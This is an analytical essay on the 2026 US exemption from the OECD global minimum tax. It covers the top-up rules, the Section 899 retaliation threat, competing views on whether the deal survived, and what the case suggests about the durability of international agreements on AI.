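# The US exemption from the global minimum tax and what it shows about international agreements on AI

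## The 2021 minimum tax, the American withdrawal and the 2026 exemption

The global minimum tax is a set of rules under which large multinational companies pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits in each country where they operate. Tax specialists call it Pillar Two because it is the second part of a deal that more than 135 countries and jurisdictions struck in October 2021. They negotiated through the Inclusive Framework, a corporate tax forum convened by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The United States helped design the minimum tax but never passed it into law. In January 2025 it renounced the deal, and a year later the other members exempted American companies from two of the three main rules.

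The US exemption is a recent test of how far an agreement among most governments can bind companies whose own government objects. Most leading AI developers are American, so the US government could also object to international proposals to tax AI profits, control the supply of computing power or set safety rules. Observers disagree about what the exemption did to the 2021 agreement, and much of that disagreement is about which rules it removed and which it left in force.

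### Why countries compete on corporate tax

A multinational can move its profit more easily than its factories. Its subsidiaries sell things to each other, and the prices they charge determine where the profit appears. Under the traditional international "arm's length" standard, these prices should match what unrelated companies would agree. That is workable for a shipment of steel, but there is often no comparable sale for a patent or a piece of software. A group can therefore place the rights in a subsidiary in a low-tax country, have its other subsidiaries pay to use them, and report much of its profit there.

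Kimberly Clausing (2026), in *The future of US international corporate tax reform*, uses the reports that American groups file with the US tax authority to show how far this has gone. (Clausing is a UCLA economist who served in Biden's Treasury when it negotiated the 2021 deal, which she favours.) In 2023 US multinationals booked more profit in Singapore, a country of about 6 million people, than in China, India, Japan and South Korea combined. They made an average of $37,000 per employee worldwide, but about $8 million per employee in the typical haven with little real business activity, such as Bermuda or the Cayman Islands.

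Governments have responded by cutting their rates, and this is a collective action problem. A government that taxes corporate profit at 25 percent risks losing investment and reported profit to neighbours that charge 15 percent, but most of that risk goes away if the neighbours also charge 25. Governments acting separately therefore set lower rates than they would if they could count on each other, and they raise the money elsewhere, typically (Clausing argues) from taxes on labour. A simple promise to keep rates up would not fix this, because the better everyone else keeps the promise, the more a country gains by staying out and becoming the only low-tax country left. A workable agreement therefore needs some way of dealing with countries that stay out.

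The governments that signed in 2021 mostly saw tax competition as a problem, and they designed the rules to address it. Some people disagree that it is a problem. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the American withdrawal and urged Congress to respond to the deal by cutting business taxes, according to Tim Shaw in *OECD to ‘Keep Working’ With US Despite Trump’s Rejection of Tax Deal*.

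### The three rules and the top-up formula

The rules apply to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. The calculation runs separately for each country where a group operates:

> effective tax rate = taxes on the group's profit in the country ÷ the group's profit in the country
>
> top-up tax = (15% − effective tax rate) × (profit in the country − substance carve-out)

The substance carve-out exempts a modest return on real activity from the minimum tax. It equals 5 percent of the group's payroll in the country plus 5 percent of the book value of its tangible assets there, with higher percentages during a ten-year transition. This gives a factory a useful carve-out but gives almost none to a subsidiary that holds patents and employs three people.

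The law firm A&O Shearman's guide *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax* uses an example to show how sensitive the formula is. A group with profit of 10,000 and tax of 1,500 has an effective rate of exactly 15 percent and owes no top-up. If the country grants it an ordinary tax credit of 100, its tax falls to 1,400 and its rate to 14 percent. Leaving the carve-out aside, the top-up is then 1 percent of 10,000, or 100, which cancels the whole credit. Republicans in Congress had this effect in mind when they complained that the deal would let foreign governments claw back American research credits.

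Which country collects the top-up depends on three rules, in this order:

1. The domestic top-up tax (known as a QDMTT). The country where the group booked the low-taxed profit has the first chance to collect the difference.
2. The parent-country rule (income inclusion rule, or IIR). If the first country does not collect, the country where the group has its headquarters charges the parent company. If the headquarters country has no such rule, a country further down the chain of ownership can charge an intermediate holding company.
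3. The backstop rule (undertaxed profits rule, or UTPR). If nobody has collected by this point, the other participating countries where the group operates do so, by denying tax deductions to its local subsidiaries or making an equivalent adjustment. They divide the amount among themselves by formula.

The backstop rule deals with countries that stay outside the agreement. If a multinational group's home government did not join, participating countries where the group had subsidiaries would collect the tax instead. The home government would then have good reason to adopt a minimum tax and keep the money. Tax havens would face the same choice, because a zero rate would not attract companies if another country topped up their tax to 15 percent.

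The backstop rule also covers profit a group makes in its home country, which drew the fiercest American objection. In principle, France could charge a US group's French subsidiary extra tax if the group had paid less than 15 percent on its profit in Texas.

No country had to adopt the rules. The OECD's *Statement on a Two-Pillar Solution to Address the Tax Challenges* (2021) gives them the status of a "common approach". Members that adopt the rules must follow the agreed design, and all members, including those that don't adopt them, accept that others may apply them in the agreed order. The United States therefore agreed in 2021, politically though not legally, that other countries could top up the taxes of American companies.

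Members also left unresolved how the new rules would treat the minimum tax that the United States had imposed since 2017 on its companies' foreign profits. That tax, known as GILTI, had a lower rate and a weaker test. In the 2021 text, members promised only to consider the conditions under which GILTI could "co-exist" with the new rules. In February 2023, according to the accounting firm Grant Thornton, they agreed on a temporary method for taking GILTI into account and put off the long-term answer. The idea of two parallel systems was therefore already under discussion before the Trump administration obtained its exemption, though the terms it obtained were much more generous than anything in the 2021 text.

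### From the agreement to the exemption

When the deal was published on 8 October 2021, 136 of the 140 members had joined, representing more than 90 percent of world GDP (OECD, 2021). Janet Yellen, then US Treasury Secretary, was one of the main forces behind it, Fatima Hussein reported for the Associated Press in *Under Biden, America got 150 countries to agree* (2026). Only the second half of the deal, the minimum tax, went ahead. The first half, Pillar One, would have moved some rights to tax the very largest companies to the countries where their customers are, and replaced national digital services taxes.

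The official timetable called for countries to pass laws in 2022 that would take effect in 2023, with the backstop rule following a year later. The timetable slipped by about a year. The EU's member states agreed unanimously in December 2022 to implement the minimum tax, and the first national laws took effect in 2024.

Only Congress can impose a tax in the United States, and Clausing points out that it failed to bring US law into line with the agreement in 2021 and 2022, even though Democrats controlled both chambers and the White House. Congress did pass a different 15 percent minimum tax in 2022, on the accounting profits of the largest corporations, but that tax also pools a company's income across countries instead of testing each country separately. By the end of Biden's term, American companies faced foreign laws that their own government had helped to write but had not adopted. A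 temporary provision, due to expire at the end of 2025, protected their domestic profits from the backstop rule.

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump signed a memorandum titled *The Organization for Economic Co-Operation and Development (OECD) Global Tax Deal* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he ordered officials to notify the OECD that American commitments under the deal had "no force or effect" in the United States unless Congress adopted them. He also gave the Treasury 60 days to list protective measures against countries whose tax rules were extraterritorial or fell disproportionately on American companies.

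The first order changed very little, as Clausing notes, because Congress had never enacted the rules. The second was a major change, because the United States had accepted in 2021 that other countries would apply the rules and was now preparing to retaliate if they applied them to American firms. In May 2025 House Republicans added a means of retaliation, Section 899, to their tax bill. It proposed a punitive tax on investors from countries with taxes that the United States considered unfair, including the backstop rule.

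The settlement came in two steps. On 28 June 2025 the G7 (2025), the group of seven large advanced economies to which the United States itself belongs, published a statement with four principles:

- American groups would be wholly outside the parent-country and backstop rules, on both their domestic and their foreign profits.
- Members would deal with any substantial risks to fair competition, or of profit shifting, that the arrangement created.
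- Work on simplifying the minimum tax for everybody would proceed alongside.
- So would work on kinder treatment of some tax credits.

The G7 also described the removal of Section 899 as "crucial" to the understanding. Congress dropped the section from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act before the tax bill became law.

Persuading the rest of the Inclusive Framework took another six months. According to A&O Shearman, many members feared that the concession would undermine the principles of the minimum tax and disadvantage their own companies. Some EU states were still objecting in December, and the year-end deadline passed without a deal. On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced that the 147 members had agreed on a package.

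The other members benefited too, with simpler calculations for their companies and more room for their governments to offer tax incentives tied to real investment. In the example above, a credit of 100 that met the new conditions would leave the group's effective rate at 15 percent, so no top-up tax would cancel it. A cap based on the group's payroll or tangible assets in the country limits how much credit can be treated this way. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, called the outcome "a historic victory". Zorka Milin of the FACT Coalition, which campaigns against tax secrecy, told Hussein that it let the most profitable American companies keep parking profits in tax havens.

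### What the exemption removes and what it leaves

The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), which contains the package, sets out the side-by-side exemption. A group whose ultimate parent company is in a recognised country can elect to treat its top-up tax as zero under the parent-country and backstop rules. The election covers all the operations the group controls, at home and abroad, and its interests in joint ventures. Eligibility depends on where the group has its headquarters, so a European group with a large American business gets no relief for that business, even though it pays the same US taxes on it as an American competitor.

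American groups still owe domestic top-up tax in every country that charges it. A country that waives this tax for exempt groups cannot expect other countries to keep recognising it. The rules also help low-tax countries, because they calculate the domestic top-up without counting any tax that the parent's country charges on the same profit. A zero-tax country can therefore start from an effective rate of zero, collect the full 15 percent, and leave the United States to credit the tax. Recognition of the US system depends on the United States giving that credit on the same terms as for other foreign taxes.

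The exemption applies only to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026. For 2024 and 2025, American groups remain subject to the full rules then in force, including the temporary protection for domestic profits, and still have to file.

Other countries may apply for recognition. The Inclusive Framework undertook to assess systems already on the books by mid-2026 and to take up further requests that countries make in 2027 or 2028. The criteria are demanding:

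- a headline corporate tax rate of at least 20 percent;
- either a domestic top-up tax or a 15 percent minimum tax on accounting profits that covers a substantial part of large groups' income;
- a broad tax on companies' foreign income, whether or not the foreign subsidiaries pay it out as dividends, with substantial safeguards against profit shifting;
- no material risk that large groups pay under 15 percent overall on their domestic profits, or under 15 percent on their foreign operations taken together.

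These criteria fit American law closely. The US federal rate is 21 percent, and the criteria's term for the alternative kind of minimum tax, "corporate alternative minimum tax", is the name of the tax that Congress passed in 2022. A&O Shearman suspects that the drafters meant to confine the exemption to American groups in practice. On 7 January 2026 the United States was the only country listed as having a recognised system in the OECD's *Central record of legislation with transitional qualified status*, and in June Clausing still described it as the only one to qualify. Countries that meet only the domestic criteria can get a narrower exemption, from the backstop rule alone and for home-country profits alone.

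Recognition requires the United States to notify the Inclusive Framework within three months if it materially weakens its system, for instance by cutting its corporate rate or repealing its tax on foreign income. The Framework will then "consider the best path forward", with no automatic consequences.

The same is true of the review, or stocktake, that members must conclude by 2029. They will look at how many countries have domestic top-up taxes, whether profits are accumulating in low-tax countries without one, and whether companies are moving their headquarters to get the exemption. They have committed to act on any substantial risks they find but have not said how, and the exemption has no expiry date. The Inclusive Framework works by consensus, so I doubt it would narrow the exemption if the United States objected. That obstacle would disappear if the US government itself wanted a change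 by then, as Clausing hopes it will.

The side-by-side package is guidance that each country has to write into its own law. It calls on countries to do this retroactively to the start of 2026, unless their constitutions forbid it. The process is slow. In July 2026 the Government of Liechtenstein put a bill before parliament that would take effect in January 2027 (*Bericht und Antrag der Regierung an den Landtag des Fürstentums Liechtenstein*, 2026). It argued mainly that Liechtenstein had to adopt the new exemptions for other countries to keep recognising its minimum tax.

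### Who collects the missing 15

An American group might earn 100 in a country with no corporate tax and 100 in a country that taxes profit at 28 percent. If it had no payroll or tangible assets in the zero-tax country, no carve-out would apply there.

The US minimum tax works by global averaging: it tests the group's foreign profits in one pool. From 2026 the rate is 12.6 percent, which is the 21 percent corporate rate on 60 percent of the income, and the group gets a credit for 90 percent of its foreign taxes. The tax before credits is 12.6 percent of 200, or 25.2. The credit is 90 percent of 28, also 25.2. The group owes the United States nothing. (Clausing uses the same two countries to illustrate averaging with a stylised 15 percent rate and also shows no tax due, though at 15 percent the group would strictly owe 2.)

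Under the global minimum tax each country stands alone. The 28 percent country is well above the floor. In the zero-tax country the effective rate is zero, and the top-up is 15 percent of 100, or 15. Who collects it depends on the exemption and on what the zero-tax country does:

| | Zero-tax country has no domestic top-up tax | Zero-tax country has a domestic top-up tax |
|---|---|---|
| Before the exemption | Other participating countries collect 15 | The zero-tax country collects 15 |
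| After the exemption | Nobody collects it | The zero-tax country collects 15 |

In the top left case, the United States has no parent-country rule of the agreed kind, so the 15 goes to a participating country where the group has an intermediate holding company or, failing that, to participating countries under the backstop rule. If the 28 percent country is the only participant, it collects the whole 15 on profit that an American group earned elsewhere. The group pays 43 in total. After the exemption it pays 28, unless the zero-tax country collects the 15 itself, in which case the group pays 43 again. The US credit for the extra 15 is then worthless, because the group has no US minimum tax left to offset.

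Without its high-tax profit, the group in the example would owe the United States 12.6 on its profit in the zero-tax country, so American groups with all their foreign profit in havens still owe minimum tax. But a group that can blend high-tax and low-tax profit can reduce the US charge to zero. The group in the example has an overall foreign rate of 14 percent, one percentage point below the floor in the recognition criteria. The United States still qualified because the test concerns material risk across all its large groups over time, and one group at 14 percent is not enough to fail it.

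The exemption also changes the incentives for zero-tax countries. Before 2026, a country that declined to tax an American group gave up revenue for no advantage, because another government would tax the group instead. Now a zero rate benefits the group again, and Clausing argues that this gives havens a reason not to adopt the minimum tax, particularly if they mainly host American subsidiaries. But a haven that adopts a domestic top-up tax collects significant revenue, sometimes largely at the expense of the US Treasury. If a group has no high-tax profit to blend with its haven profit, a 15 percent tax in the haven raises its total rate only from 12.6 to 15 percent, because the US tax disappears. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Sloan Speck, 2026) discusses a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda all expect substantial windfalls from the minimum tax.

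### Why the case bears on AI

The exemption depends on where a company is headquartered, so it is open to Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and to OpenAI and Anthropic once their revenues are large enough for the rules to apply. Much of what these companies sell relies on software and other intangible assets, whose profits are the easiest to book in a low-tax country. Clausing expects further disputes over which countries may tax globally important AI firms, and sees them as a subject for a future round of negotiations.

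The United States did not break a treaty or repeal a law when it withdrew from the 2021 deal, because the deal was a political statement and Congress had never passed legislation to enact it. One administration helped write the rules, and the next objected when other countries applied them to American companies. The same could happen to an AI agreement that relied on an American signature without legislation behind it.

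## The view that the agreement survived

Even after the exemption, American companies owe the domestic top-up tax in any country that charges it. If most low-tax countries charge it, American companies will pay about 15 percent in places where they used to pay very little, whether or not the US government approves. Several people who wanted the 2021 agreement to work have therefore concluded that it survived.

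### What they think survived

Pascal Saint-Amans ran tax policy at the OECD while governments negotiated the minimum tax, so he has a stake in whether it survived. He argues in *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026) that it did. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, published the paper eight days after the package. Saint-Amans doesn't much like the package, though. He describes the tax as "preserved, though in an explicitly asymmetric form", and thinks American companies have gained a competitive advantage.

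Saint-Amans's main evidence is the spread of domestic top-up taxes. By his count, 46 jurisdictions had one in January 2026, including most of those with low or no corporate tax, and the package added measures to encourage others to adopt one. He thinks this undercuts the US Treasury's claim of victory. The spread may also annoy Congress, because estimates of what the US tax on foreign profits would raise did not allow for so many countries taxing American groups first. He also values the common forms, exchange of information and peer review behind the tax, which require governments to keep working together. Every member accepted the package, including China and India, despite reservations about a deal tilted towards the United States. He thinks the whole tax could have unravelled without it.

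Milin and Georges similarly conclude in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, written for the FACT Coalition, that "a somewhat diluted minimum standard is still a minimum standard". They prefer the deal to a collapse or to American retaliation, but would much rather Congress brought US law up to the international standard.

The Fair Tax Foundation's *The global minimum tax is bruised but very much alive and kicking* suggests that the diluted tax will raise perhaps 25 to 30 percent less than earlier estimates. The OECD had expected $155 to $192 billion, so more than $100 billion would remain. The estimate of the loss is rough because the foundation cites only a Dutch assessment of 26 percent and a British one of 30 percent, and two European countries are weak evidence for a global figure. A low-tax country that collects its own top-up tax should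 lose less from the exemption than a country that relied on the other two rules.

Jeff Goldstein, a former Biden administration official writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues in *Despite US exemptions, the show goes on* (2026) that governments can adjust a working system far more easily than they can start again. As officials and companies learn how the rules operate, the system becomes the default, and later governments can change a rate or repair a defect without renegotiating the whole system. Goldstein seems right that starting again is hard, but governments can also use an existing framework to weaken the rules, as they did in January 2026. Tightening them again would probably need American agreement.

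### Why Washington negotiated

In its first year, the second Trump administration left a record number of international organisations, but it chose to negotiate over a tax deal it had already renounced. UC Berkeley political scientist Margaret Kenney (2026) gives three reasons for this choice in *Why a Populist Trump Administration Struck a Side Deal with the OECD*. She sees the episode as modest grounds for hope about cooperation with the United States.

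The first is that retaliation would also have hurt the United States. By the start of 2026 the minimum tax was in effect in 62 jurisdictions. Punishing investors from all of them would have driven investment out of the United States, so Kenney doubts that the administration could have followed through. The figure of 62 probably overstates how many Section 899 would have hit, because it was aimed at countries that applied the backstop rule to American companies, and some of the 62 had only a domestic top-up tax. But Kenney's argument doesn't depend on the exact count. John Vella (2025), in *The Global Minimum Tax and The Future of International Taxation*, also notes that the retaliatory taxes could have hurt the United States by making it less attractive to foreign companies.

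Kenney's second reason is that wrecking the OECD deal through retaliation could have strengthened the case for moving international tax talks from the OECD to the United Nations, where a majority can decide. Low- and middle-income countries want this move. The United States opposes it, and its representative walked out of a UN tax negotiation in February 2025. Kenney cites no American official who gave this concern as a motive. A rival minimum tax was also not close, since the Fair Tax Foundation reports that the UN talks, which aim for a convention in 2027, had begun no substantive work on one. If American officials did fear the move, they feared losing a forum where the United States can block decisions.

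Her third reason is that the United States already had a minimum tax that other countries could recognise. Together these reasons explain fairly well why Washington preferred a deal to a fight. They explain the terms less well, because the US government got nearly everything it asked for even though it had found its own threat too expensive to carry out.

### Why a low-tax country would collect the tax

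The domestic top-up tax was added in the detailed model rules of December 2021, two months after the political agreement, as a concession that gave low-tax countries the first claim on the revenue. Within weeks, Noked (2022) argued in *The Case for Domestic Minimum Taxes on Multinationals* that many countries would benefit from adopting one.

In *International Tax Competition and Coordination with a Global Minimum Tax*, the Oxford economist Michael Devereux (2022) explains why countries have an incentive to collect the minimum tax themselves. If enough other countries apply the parent-country and backstop rules, a group taxed at 5 percent in one country will pay the missing 10 percent somewhere, so the low-tax country can collect it without becoming less attractive. Devereux adds that a country could even cut its ordinary corporate tax on these groups to zero, charge only the top-up, and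 still keep all the revenue.

Only a few large economies need to apply the other two rules for this to work. Devereux reports that in 2018, groups with no subsidiary in another G7 country earned only 4 percent of the profit of large American multinationals, while groups with a British subsidiary earned 86 percent. The rest of the G7 could therefore have applied the backstop rule to the groups that earned almost all of this profit, even if the United States had stayed out.

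The exemption removed that pressure for American groups, but they are only about a quarter of the groups covered by the minimum tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Side by Side’ Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two’s Staying Power* (2026). If a country declines to collect the tax from the other groups, another government usually collects it instead. The country also gives up revenue from American subsidiaries on its territory, which it can tax under its own law without an American signature.

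### Where the incentive weakens

Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* describes the package as a shift from relying on the backstop rule to relying on wide adoption of domestic top-up taxes. This is risky because the backstop rule was a large part of the reason for countries to adopt those taxes.

Take a zero-tax country where large foreign groups book 1,000 of profit, with no carve-out. A domestic top-up tax raises 150. If the country repeals it, the result depends on whose profit it hosts:

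| | American groups book 200 of the 1,000 | American groups book 800 of the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue the country gives up | 150 | 150 |
| Amount other countries collect from non-American groups | 120 | 30 |
| Most that American groups can save | 30 | 120 |

Before the exemption, other governments would have collected the full 150 in both cases. Now a country with few American groups still gives most of the money to foreign treasuries when it repeals its tax, while a country that hosts mainly American groups can turn most of it into a tax cut for them. The cut is worth the full 120 only if those groups have enough high-tax profit elsewhere to eliminate their US minimum tax. If they have no such profit, they owe the United States 12.6 percent and save only about 19. Either way, the country gains from repeal only if the extra American business is worth more to it than the 150 it gave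 up.

The Irish law firm Matheson sets out the same choice in *Side-by-side… until it isn't*. No country had suggested repealing its domestic top-up tax at the time, but these taxes are optional, and Matheson expects that one repeal would force competing countries to reconsider.

A cheaper option for a low-tax country would be to exempt only American groups and keep charging everyone else. Barbados did something like this for 2024, when the backstop rule was not yet in force. Saint-Amans recalls on Skadden's podcast *Navigating Pillar Two* (2026) that the OECD tolerated it for that year only. Under the 2026 package, such a tax would lose recognition, and a German group could owe Germany a full top-up on profit that the low-tax country had already taxed. But that penalty falls on non-American groups, so it does little to deter a country that hosts hardly any.

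The incentive also depends partly on the United States. A country can charge the tax without American consent, but the United States decides whether to credit it against American tax. Without the credit, a group with all its foreign profit in low-tax countries would pay both taxes and would have good reason to move the profit to a country with no top-up. Saint-Amans thinks that in that case "nobody outside the EU will keep" the domestic tax and the deal would collapse. The United States committed to giving the credit. Loren Ponds, a partner at the law firm Skadden, expects it to do so but has heard Treasury officials say that they would apply their own domestic rules to the question.

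Devereux identified both weak points in 2022. He wrote that the better the domestic taxes worked, the less money the backstop rule would raise, and that governments might stop paying to maintain a rule that earned them nothing. He thought the United States was unlikely to retaliate against countries that used the backstop rule, because Washington had signed the agreement, but warned that retaliation could significantly affect whether other countries kept the rule.

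### Recognition of an existing American tax

The other members could present the exemption as recognition of an equivalent system because the United States already had a tax on foreign profits. Kenney points out that the OECD had partly modelled the global tax on that American tax. The OECD package justifies the exemption on the basis that some countries already have minimum taxes with similar aims and overlapping scope, but it keeps the common system as the primary one. The other members would have found it much harder to justify exempting a country with no comparable tax in this way.

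The idea also predated the 2026 arrangement. Saint-Amans told Skadden's hosts that in 2018 and 2019 the OECD had in mind a global rate of 12.5 percent, when the American rate was 10.5 percent. Steven Mnuchin, Treasury Secretary in Trump's first term, was content for other countries to go ahead as long as they left the United States out. The global rate is now 15 percent and the American rate about 12.6 percent, and Saint-Amans sees the 2026 arrangement as largely a return to that earlier position. The rates are close, though the American tax still uses global averaging.

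Congress made recognition easier in 2025 by strengthening the American tax. Vella thinks this change and the spread of domestic top-up taxes somewhat reassured the other G7 governments. He considers "capitulation" too simple a description of a difficult choice.

The form of the exemption helped the EU as well. Changing its minimum tax directive requires unanimity, which would have been very hard to get. But the directive already allows for safe harbours, exceptions agreed at the OECD that set the top-up tax to zero. Because the negotiators wrote the exemption as a safe harbour, the European Commission could argue that the directive didn't need to change. Wolters Kluwer considers it an open question whether this approach is legally sufficient.

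Recognizing two systems as equivalent does not guarantee that they are. Saint-Amans remembers writing a footnote that treated FATCA, an American law on foreign bank accounts, as equivalent to the international standard for exchanging account information. He admits that the two were not equivalent, because the American law is not reciprocal. He thinks the United States has always had some kind of free pass, though it used to ask for it more politely.

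The US accepted some conditions this time. Milin and Georges argue that it could lose its recognised status if it breaks them. In a passage the Fair Tax Foundation quotes, the Cato Institute complains that the same conditions would restrict future Congresses. Both may be overestimating the conditions' effect, because a breach has no automatic consequence.

### What this view predicts

If the agreement survived in the way Saint-Amans and the others describe, several things should happen by the 2029 review:

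- Low-tax countries keep their domestic top-up taxes and more countries adopt them, even where most of the foreign business is American. Saint-Amans calls possible pressure to remove these taxes "the test in the next two or three years".
- The United States goes on crediting them.
- Few other countries win the same exemption. Tim Sarson, in *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump’s exemption*, thinks the criteria leave little room for countries without an American-style minimum tax. Sarson is head of tax policy at the accounting firm KPMG.
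- Washington keeps bargaining inside the OECD and does not bring back Section 899. Ponds doubts that it could make the same threat twice with the same force.

Goldstein's argument also implies that governments will repair the tax when it is politically possible. The review is due shortly after the US presidential election of November 2028, and the Fair Tax Foundation considers that timing shrewd. The clearest evidence against the view that the agreement survived would be the repeal of the minimum tax by a low-tax country that hosts mainly American groups, especially if competing countries followed.

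## The view that American threats decided the outcome

Clausing also thinks the agreement survived in a weakened form, and she attributes the weakening to the American threats, which she says "were effective". Most of the countries that had enacted the minimum tax had also enacted the backstop rule, but they agreed not to apply it to American companies. If Clausing is right, a dominant state can exempt its own firms from a rule that other countries have already enacted, as long as it can hurt those countries badly enough in some other way.

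### How Section 899 would have worked

The House of Representatives passed Section 899 on 22 May 2025 as part of its tax bill. It covered countries with the backstop rule, a digital services tax or a diverted profits tax (a British and Australian tax aimed at profit shifting), and it allowed other taxes to be added to that list. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, it would have applied to a covered country's government, residents and companies, and to any other company in which its residents held more than half. American-owned entities were generally exempt.

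These investors would have paid more on dividends, royalties, some interest and the profits of businesses they ran in the United States. The normal US tax on dividends going abroad is 30 percent, which treaties typically cut to 15. Section 899 would have added 5 percentage points in the first year and another 5 for each year the offending tax stayed in force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Remedies Against Unfair Foreign Taxes* (2026), the rate could have risen to 20 points above the full 30 percent, or 50 percent, even for investors who started at a treaty rate. A shareholder who started at 15 percent would have paid 20 percent in the first year and 50 percent by the seventh.

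The United States already had a minimum tax on companies that reduce their US profit through deductible payments to affiliates abroad. Section 899 would also have raised this tax's rate to 12.5 percent for the American subsidiaries of groups from the listed countries, widened its base and removed their credits.

The Senate Finance Committee proposed a milder version in June. It capped the increase at 15 percentage points and applied it on top of the treaty rate, so the same shareholder would have paid at most 30 percent. It also delayed the start by a year, to 2027, as Xafa (2025) noted in a newspaper commentary. Congress's estimators expected the Senate version to raise $52 billion over ten years, compared with $116 billion for the House version.

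Neither version became law. On 26 June Bessent announced an understanding with the G7 and asked Congress to drop the section. The chairmen of the two tax committees agreed to drop it the same day, but warned of "immediate action" if other countries walked away from the deal or implemented it slowly, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Chairman Smith and Chairman Crapo Applaud Trump Admin for G7 International Tax Agreement* (2025). Jason Smith, who chairs the House committee, repeated the warning in September after a private meeting with the Treasury's head of tax policy, saying "We will absolutely pass that bill", according to Bloomberg Government's *Treasury Looks to Revive ‘Revenge Tax’ if OECD Deal Falls Short* (2025).

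### Tariffs and defence

Clausing counts tariffs and reduced cooperation in other areas among the threats. The day after the House vote, Trump called for a 50 percent tariff on EU goods from 1 June. Reuters reported that Germany had the most to lose because it had sold goods worth €161 billion to the United States the year before. A finance minister deciding that month whether to defend the backstop rule also had to consider a much larger trade dispute.

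The security pressure is harder to document. Europe relied on American forces while the administration openly questioned its commitment to defend the continent, and Clausing observes that many governments are now more concerned with tariffs and security than with the minimum tax. These concerns gave governments a reason to avoid a dispute over tax, but they are weaker evidence of pressure than a draft law that specifies tax rates.

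Hakelberg and Roland (2025), researchers at Leuphana University in Germany, drew the opposite lesson from Europe's dependence. In their peer-reviewed paper, *Trumpian Neomercantilism, European Fiscal Capacity and the Global Minimum Tax*, they urged the EU to keep the backstop rule, partly because Europe would need the money. By one estimate they cite, replacing American military capabilities would cost the EU and Britain an extra €250 billion a year in the short term. Profit shifting was costing France about €13 billion a year in corporate tax and Germany about €23 billion.

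They call the administration's policy neomercantilist, meaning that it treats economic relations as a contest in which one country's gain is another's loss. They group its campaign against the minimum tax with its tariffs and its pressure on European digital and AI regulation. They doubt that technical adjustments can satisfy a government that thinks this way, because a concession would only invite more demands.

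Hakelberg and Roland argued that the EU could refuse because American companies cannot leave its market. The EU had long been unable to use that strength in taxation, since each member state controlled its own corporate tax. The 2022 directive changed this by obliging member states to apply the backstop rule and letting the European Commission judge whether a foreign system complied. Hakelberg and Roland expected Section 899 to backfire by driving investment out of the United States. They advised European governments to hold firm while pressure built from banks and multinationals, which were already lobbying senators against the measure.

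The journal accepted the paper on 16 June 2025. Ten days later, the G7 secured the removal of Section 899 by agreeing to the exemption, so nobody found out whether the lobbying alone would have been enough.

### The unanimity argument the EU did not use

In his January 2026 Bruegel paper, Saint-Amans writes that the EU could have resisted by telling Washington it could not get the unanimity needed to change its minimum tax directive. The directive states explicitly that the American system is not compatible with the international rules, and without a change the backstop rule would have applied to American companies by default. Being unable to concede can strengthen a negotiator's position, because the other side has less reason to press. "Instead", Saint-Amans writes, "fear of US retaliation prevailed". The threat receded only when France and Germany fell in line in June.

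The argument probably would not have worked for long. Section 899 would have penalised a country for having the backstop rule, whatever its reason. If one member state had blocked the change, Washington would have known which government to press. The directive's clause on safe harbours also let the Commission avoid a vote, as it later did.

Saint-Amans himself did not expect unanimity to be an obstacle when the G7 reached its understanding. He wrote in Bruegel's *The implications of G7 agreement on the global minimum tax* (2025) that France, Germany and Italy, the EU's hardliners on the minimum tax, had just accepted the exemption. He thought the concession "rewards threats by the US". The EU could still have used the unanimity argument to gain time, which mattered because Republicans wanted to enact the tax bill by 4 July.

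Enforcement without American help also looked feasible. Friedrich Heinemann, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, said in *Friedrich Heinemann on Trump’s Rejection of Tax Agreement* that EU countries could ask the local subsidiaries of American groups for worldwide tax information and charge them if necessary. The weak point was that the United States might forbid its companies to cooperate.

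### An illustration of the bargaining

A government can rationally give way to a threat that it thinks will probably never be carried out. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the backstop rule would raise $1 billion for a country and that American retaliation would cost it $4 billion. If *p* is the probability of retaliation:

> expected gain from keeping the rule = $1 billion − (*p* × $4 billion)

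The gain is zero when *p* is 25 percent. At 20 percent the country gains $200 million on average, and at 30 percent it loses $200 million. The threshold is the revenue divided by the cost of retaliation, so if retaliation cost $10 billion, the country would give way whenever *p* was above 10 percent.

But retaliation also hurts the United States, as Kenney pointed out, and this affects how likely it is. EY (2025), an accounting firm, estimated that Section 899 would reduce American GDP by an average of $55 billion a year in the first decade and $100 billion a year in the long run. It produced the estimate for the Global Business Alliance, a lobby for foreign multinationals that opposed the tax, and warned that the figures were very uncertain. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation also expected the tax to lose revenue in later years, nearly $13 billion in 2033 and 2034, according to the Global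 Business Alliance's *The Revenge Tax Slowdown* (2025), as foreign companies scaled back their American operations.

The damage to the United States depends on how many countries it hits. If it punished only Belgium, investors from Canada or Japan could buy much of what Belgians sold. If it punished most of the large investing countries at once, there would be few others to replace them. The cost should therefore rise faster than the number of countries. To continue the illustration, let ten countries each collect $1 billion from American companies, and let retaliation against *n* of them cost the United States *n*² ÷ 5 billion dollars:

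| Countries that keep the rule | Tax on American companies | Cost to the US of retaliating against all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 5 | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| 10 | $10 billion | $20 billion |

Retaliating against one country would cost the United States little, but retaliating against ten would cost it twice as much as the tax it wants to stop. Each of the ten can therefore reasonably put the chance of retaliation below 25 percent and keep the rule. This works only while they trust each other. A country that expects the other nine to give way also expects to face the threat alone, as in the top row, and will give way first if it can.

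The real group was large. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 90 percent of foreign direct investment in the United States came from Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia. Of these, only Canada had no tax on the list of targets. By this reasoning, the threat should have been hard to believe.

The threat was more believable than the table suggests. Section 899 would have raised money at first, with more than 85 percent of the ten-year revenue arriving in the first five years, so members of Congress could vote for it long before it started losing money. A government may also accept a loss in one dispute to be taken seriously in the next.

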